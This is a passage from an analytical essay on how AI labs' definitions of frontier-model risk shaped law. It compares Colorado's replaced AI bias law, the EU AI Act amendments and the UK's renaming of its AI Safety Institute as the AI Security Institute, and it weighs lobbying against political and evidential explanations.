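- **24 April:** The Justice Department (2026) announced that it was seeking to join xAI's side. It argued that Colorado violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups, while exempting discrimination meant to advance diversity.
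- **27 April:** A federal magistrate judge paused enforcement. Colorado's own attorney general had joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking to suspend the case's deadlines, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported.
- **14 May:** Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which had passed the state House by 57 votes to 6.

The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), it covers technology that materially influences decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services. Deployers must tell people when they are dealing with the technology and explain its role in plain language within 30 days of an unfavorable decision. People can correct wrong data about themselves and ask for a human to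 reconsider the decision.

Colorado's new framework is weaker than the law it replaced. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* notes that legislators dropped the duty of care and the yearly assessments, and gives the maximum penalty as $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix any fixable problem before suing.

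It is harder to judge whether Colorado's law is weaker than SB 53. California's maximum penalty is 50 times higher, but there could be far more violations under Colorado's law. If a court counted each person separately, an employer that failed to notify 50 rejected applicants could owe $1 million, as much as a lab could owe for one violation of SB 53. Colorado's law also gives individuals rights that SB 53 does not, and they can still sue for discrimination under older laws.

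The replacement is weakest on prevention. Suppose a hiring tool rejects older applicants twice as often as equally qualified younger ones. An applicant who asks for human review might get one decision changed but could not see the pattern. The 2024 law would have required companies to look for such patterns before anyone complained, much as SB 53 requires large developers to look for catastrophic risks.

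### High-risk systems, deepfakes and companion chatbots

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, are at least as demanding on paper as its rules for the most capable models. The high-risk rules require risk management, human oversight and an assessment before sale. As adopted in 2024, the Act set the same maximum fine for breaking either set of rules, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

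Duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Most high-risk rules were due a year later, but the July 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The Act will therefore have required labs to manage systemic risks for more than two years before it requires the makers of hiring software to manage discrimination, although older equality and data protection laws still apply to employers.

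The amendment weakened some protections against bias, but it also eased a legal limit on searching for it. Such searches often require data on ethnicity, health or other sensitive matters, which EU law normally restricts. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems could use an exception for this purpose. The text in the Official Journal of the European Union extends the exception to deployers of those systems and to companies that make or use other AI systems.

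The same amendment banned AI systems for "nudification", which make realistic sexual images of real people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems designed for this and general systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images because they lack reasonable safeguards. It starts on 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links the ban to a scandal over xAI's chatbot Grok.

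Under the AI Act, banned practices carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, more than twice the maximum for ignoring a systemic risk. Sexual deepfakes do not appear on the labs' main lists of dangerous capabilities, but European legislators used the labs' vocabulary to address them. The amendment's recitals describe suitable safeguards in terms such as "refusal training" and "runtime prompt guardrails".

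American law shows a similar pattern. The federal Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and required online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. In October 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53, Governor Newsom signed SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots that people use for friendship or emotional support. Operators must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000, while SB 53 gives victims of a catastrophe no such right.

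The third premise is therefore false as a general claim. Two of the harms outside the labs' list were regulated, through a ban, a federal criminal offense and a right to sue. Efforts to regulate discrimination were less successful, because Colorado and the EU both postponed their rules and Colorado then cut its own back.

In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published by the think tank the Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado argues for keeping frontier laws, which deal with how companies build models, separate from civil rights rules, which deal with how people use them. Maldonado says that combining the two would turn "frontier" into a catch-all. This is a good reason to have two laws, but it doesn't help someone in a state that has passed only one.

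### How a definition could have this effect without lobbying

In *AI Safety on Whose Terms?*, published in *Science* in 2023, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, made an influential case against the narrow approach. Lazar's summary, *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, describes the article as a call for "sociotechnical" AI safety, which studies a model's risks as part of the larger systems in which people use it. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* puts the article first on its reading list and adds that safety engineers have long worked this way.

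A tenant-screening model may predict missed rent accurately on average, and a landlord who uses it as one piece of evidence may do little harm. But if every large landlord in a city uses it and none allows appeals, a family with one misleading entry in its records could be unable to rent anywhere. The model is the same in both cases, so no test of the model alone would reveal the difference.

This is a strong argument for the fourth premise when applied to legal definitions. Shevlane and colleagues left such harms off their list, which was sensible for a paper about model tests. But when legislators build a law around dangerous capabilities, the law has the same limits as the testing method. This can happen without any lab lobbying for it, because officials with little time will tend to regulate the risks that already have a definition, a test and a model document.

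Governments had broader definitions available. The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, whose preparation Nelson had led, treated discrimination and bias as matters of safety, according to *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024). At the time of the Bletchley summit, Vice President Kamala Harris said in a speech that governments had to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals and communities. *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Chen, 2023) objected that the speech still tied policy to the idea of "safe AI". Harris was trying to widen the agenda, but she kept the existing term and broadened its meaning.

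### Evidence, politics and ease of drafting

The available evidence does not explain why governments gave so much attention to catastrophes in 2023. Researchers had already documented prejudiced systems in policing and hiring, as Noel Sharkey said in the comment quoted by Making Science Public. The feared catastrophes were still forecasts. If governments had ranked harms by the number of known victims, discrimination would have come first. A government may reasonably prepare for a disaster that has not happened, but it then has to rely on someone's judgment about which disasters are plausible. In 2023, much of that judgment came from labs and people close to them.

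Evidence about cyberattacks was far better by 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April. The Trump administration had spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI and trying to override state safety laws. Within about two months of the announcement, it had ordered a voluntary testing program and used export controls against a new Anthropic model. Representative Lori Trahan wrote that she had come to support a federal bill because of Mythos.

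The labs' definitions had been available for almost three years without persuading this administration, so the new capabilities better explain its change of mind. Mythos also helps to explain why members of Congress wanted a law in 2026, but the earlier authors still influenced its wording. Bullock reports that the draft of the Great American AI Act took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53.

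Worry about AI catastrophes is also older than the labs' policies. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) says that people have defined AI safety in terms of catastrophic harm for as long as the phrase has existed, although the paper argues against a sharp line between catastrophic risks and others. This is evidence that labs did not invent the concern in 2023 to distract from other harms. It is weaker evidence that the labs' influence didn't matter, because several of them grew out of the community that already had this concern. The older concern may have produced both the labs' definitions and officials' interest in them.

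A third explanation is that frontier laws are easier to write. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that because few companies build such systems, the law can deal with them without greatly expanding government capacity. SB 53's heavier duties cover only a handful of companies. Colorado's 2024 law would have covered employers, landlords, lenders and insurers across the state, many of which had never considered themselves AI businesses. The EU postponed its high-risk rules partly because technical standards and national supervision were not ready. But frontier laws were also easy to write because the labs and their collaborators had already done much of the drafting.

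Party politics explains much of the rest, at least in the United States. The table compares four harms by whether the two 2023 papers on frontier models (Shevlane et al. and Anderljung et al.) include them, and by how far Democrats and Republicans agree about them.

| Harm | In the 2023 papers? | Agreement between US parties | Result in American law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks | Yes | Broad | Covered by frontier laws in three states |
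| Persuasion and disinformation | Yes | Little | Left out of those laws |
| Sexual deepfakes | No | Broad | Federal crime |
| Algorithmic discrimination | No | Little | Strict law in Colorado, replaced before it took effect |

In these four cases, agreement between the parties predicts the result better than the authors' list. The Take It Down Act passed the House of Representatives by 409 votes to 2. By contrast, in its announcement about Colorado, the Justice Department condemned laws that "require AI companies to infect their products with woke DEI ideology" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Colorado's replacement law, which left out the duties that had caused most of the trouble, won broad support from both parties, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). Its sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, described the earlier law as "pretty aggressive".

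Four cases are too few to answer the question, and politics does not fully explain the second row. A Democratic White House left disinformation out of its 2023 definition of a dual-use foundation model. The constitutional protection of free speech was probably one reason, since a law against persuasive text is much harder to defend in court than a law against nerve agents.

People outside the labs also wanted a narrow meaning of "safety". In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, Mike Solana of the investment firm Founders Fund called it "totally absurd" to confuse threats to civilization with complaints about who appears in generated images. He thought the confusion helped "people obsessed with the DEI stuff".

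Colorado also shows that a lab can affect the rules on other harms without defining any terms. xAI challenged the state's law in court, on grounds that had nothing to do with frontier models. The lawsuit was probably not the main reason legislators replaced the law, which they had been trying to revise since 2024, but it may have hurried them. They introduced the new bill four days after the judge's order.

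### From "Safety" to "Security" in the United Kingdom

The UK is an unusually clear example of a government that kept the labs' term but changed the list of risks. In September 2023, the government described frontier AI in almost the same words as the Anderljung group's summary. That November, it turned its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute and announced in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that the institute would explore "all the risks", from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI.

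Officials defended that breadth. The chair of a House of Commons committee asked Matt Clifford, who had helped organize the Bletchley summit, whether unacceptable bias in an AI was a safety risk. Clifford replied, "I think it is a safety risk."

On 14 February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle also said its work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with the statement about bias unless the institute had been doing little work on bias.

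| | November 2023 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute |
| Models it studies | Frontier AI | Frontier AI |
| Bias | Included | Excluded |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not named in the launch remit | Named as priorities |
| Loss of control | Included | Still a concern |

Who wrote the definition of "frontier AI" does not easily explain the change, since the government used the term both before and after it. The new priorities also differ from the labs' lists by including fraud and child sexual abuse. In a letter to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said that the change would match what the public expected of such an institute. Political reasons are also plausible, since a new government had taken office in July 2024 and President Trump, a critic of AI rules about bias, had returned to office less than four weeks before the announcement.

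The government announced an agreement with Anthropic in the same press release. The agreement concerned the use of AI in public services and the economy, and its timing is weak evidence that Anthropic had anything to do with the remit.

Kyle wrote that other parts of the department were addressing bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and work on AI assurance, which means checking that systems are trustworthy. The challenge, a competition that had opened in 2023, offered up to £400,000 in grants, while the government had announced £100 million for the taskforce that became the institute. The sums paid for very different things, but a grant competition cannot test a leading model before its release, so the government used a weaker tool for bias as well as a separate one.

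Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, told The Independent that he was worried by the government agency's decision to drop its focus on bias in AI (*Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) warned about the UK institute's new partnership with a defense laboratory, because AI Now considers frontier models too vulnerable to cyberattack for defense use.

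### What only the labs knew

Defenders of the labs reply that somebody had to write the definitions, and that in 2023 few others could have done it. Outsiders could test an unreleased model only if its developer let them, as OpenAI had let ARC Evals test GPT-4. Officials working alone might have written definitions that matched no real system, or focused on risks that the next model made irrelevant.

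This explains why labs had a role in defining risks that come from a model's abilities, but not why their list should be the whole list. A lab knows best whether its model can find flaws in software, but a civil rights lawyer probably knows more about how employers discriminate.

Defenders can add that the definitions now bind the companies that helped write them, since California can penalize a large developer that breaks its own framework. But how tightly a framework binds a company depends on what the company put in it. Bullock calls xAI's SB 53 framework "barebones", with only general descriptions of how the company reduces risks, and says California has no realistic way to demand more.

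### Studies and comparisons that could separate the causes

No study has yet isolated the effect of authorship, but two from 2026 examine related kinds of influence. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied the public comments US agencies receive when they seek input on AI policy. They started with 13,698 comments and removed short ones, duplicates and mass campaigns. They used a language model to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664, which concerned 40 proposed rules and requests for information.

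Tran and colleagues found that, for comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence overall, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied significantly more research and legal sources. If companies controlled policy by overwhelming officials with technical material, their comments should have contained the most evidence. The researchers found "little support" for the idea that industry captures regulators through public comments alone.

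This somewhat weakens the claim that only developers had the relevant knowledge, although a lab's private test results would not show up as citations. The study measures what commenters supplied but not how agencies used it. Most of the definitions also spread in other ways, such as through state bills, executive orders and the EU code. Tran and colleagues repeat the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule can match a group's wishes even if the group has not captured the regulator. For example, a law about biological weapons may please Anthropic, but it would also please a voter who had never heard of the company.

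The other study is more favorable to the critics. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analyzed six US Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses, overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Leach argues that the witnesses shaped how senators understood AI and its effects, and made some kinds of regulation seem unworkable or even anti-American. But one hearing was about journalism and another about election deepfakes, so industry witnesses did not keep the discussion to the labs' list of risks. The study also doesn't show what the senators would have done if they had heard from other witnesses.

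Comparing states is another way to test the fourth premise. If frontier definitions crowd out other rules, states that adopted them should have weaker protection against algorithmic discrimination than states that did not. So far the pattern is closer to the reverse. California and Illinois have both frontier laws and rules on discriminatory automated decisions, according to Maldonado. Colorado, which has no frontier law, cut back its discrimination rules. This is only weak evidence, because California and Illinois tend to regulate business heavily. A stronger test would follow many states over several years and compare how their discrimination bills progressed before and after they passed a frontier law.

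Comparing drafts of the EU code tests the influence of the AI Act's definition of systemic risk within a single legal tradition. The definition did not change between the second and third drafts, so something else must explain why discrimination became an optional risk. Full minutes of the labs' workshops with the chairs, together with the written comments on the second draft, would show whether the labs asked for the change, the chairs had already decided on it for legal reasons, or both.
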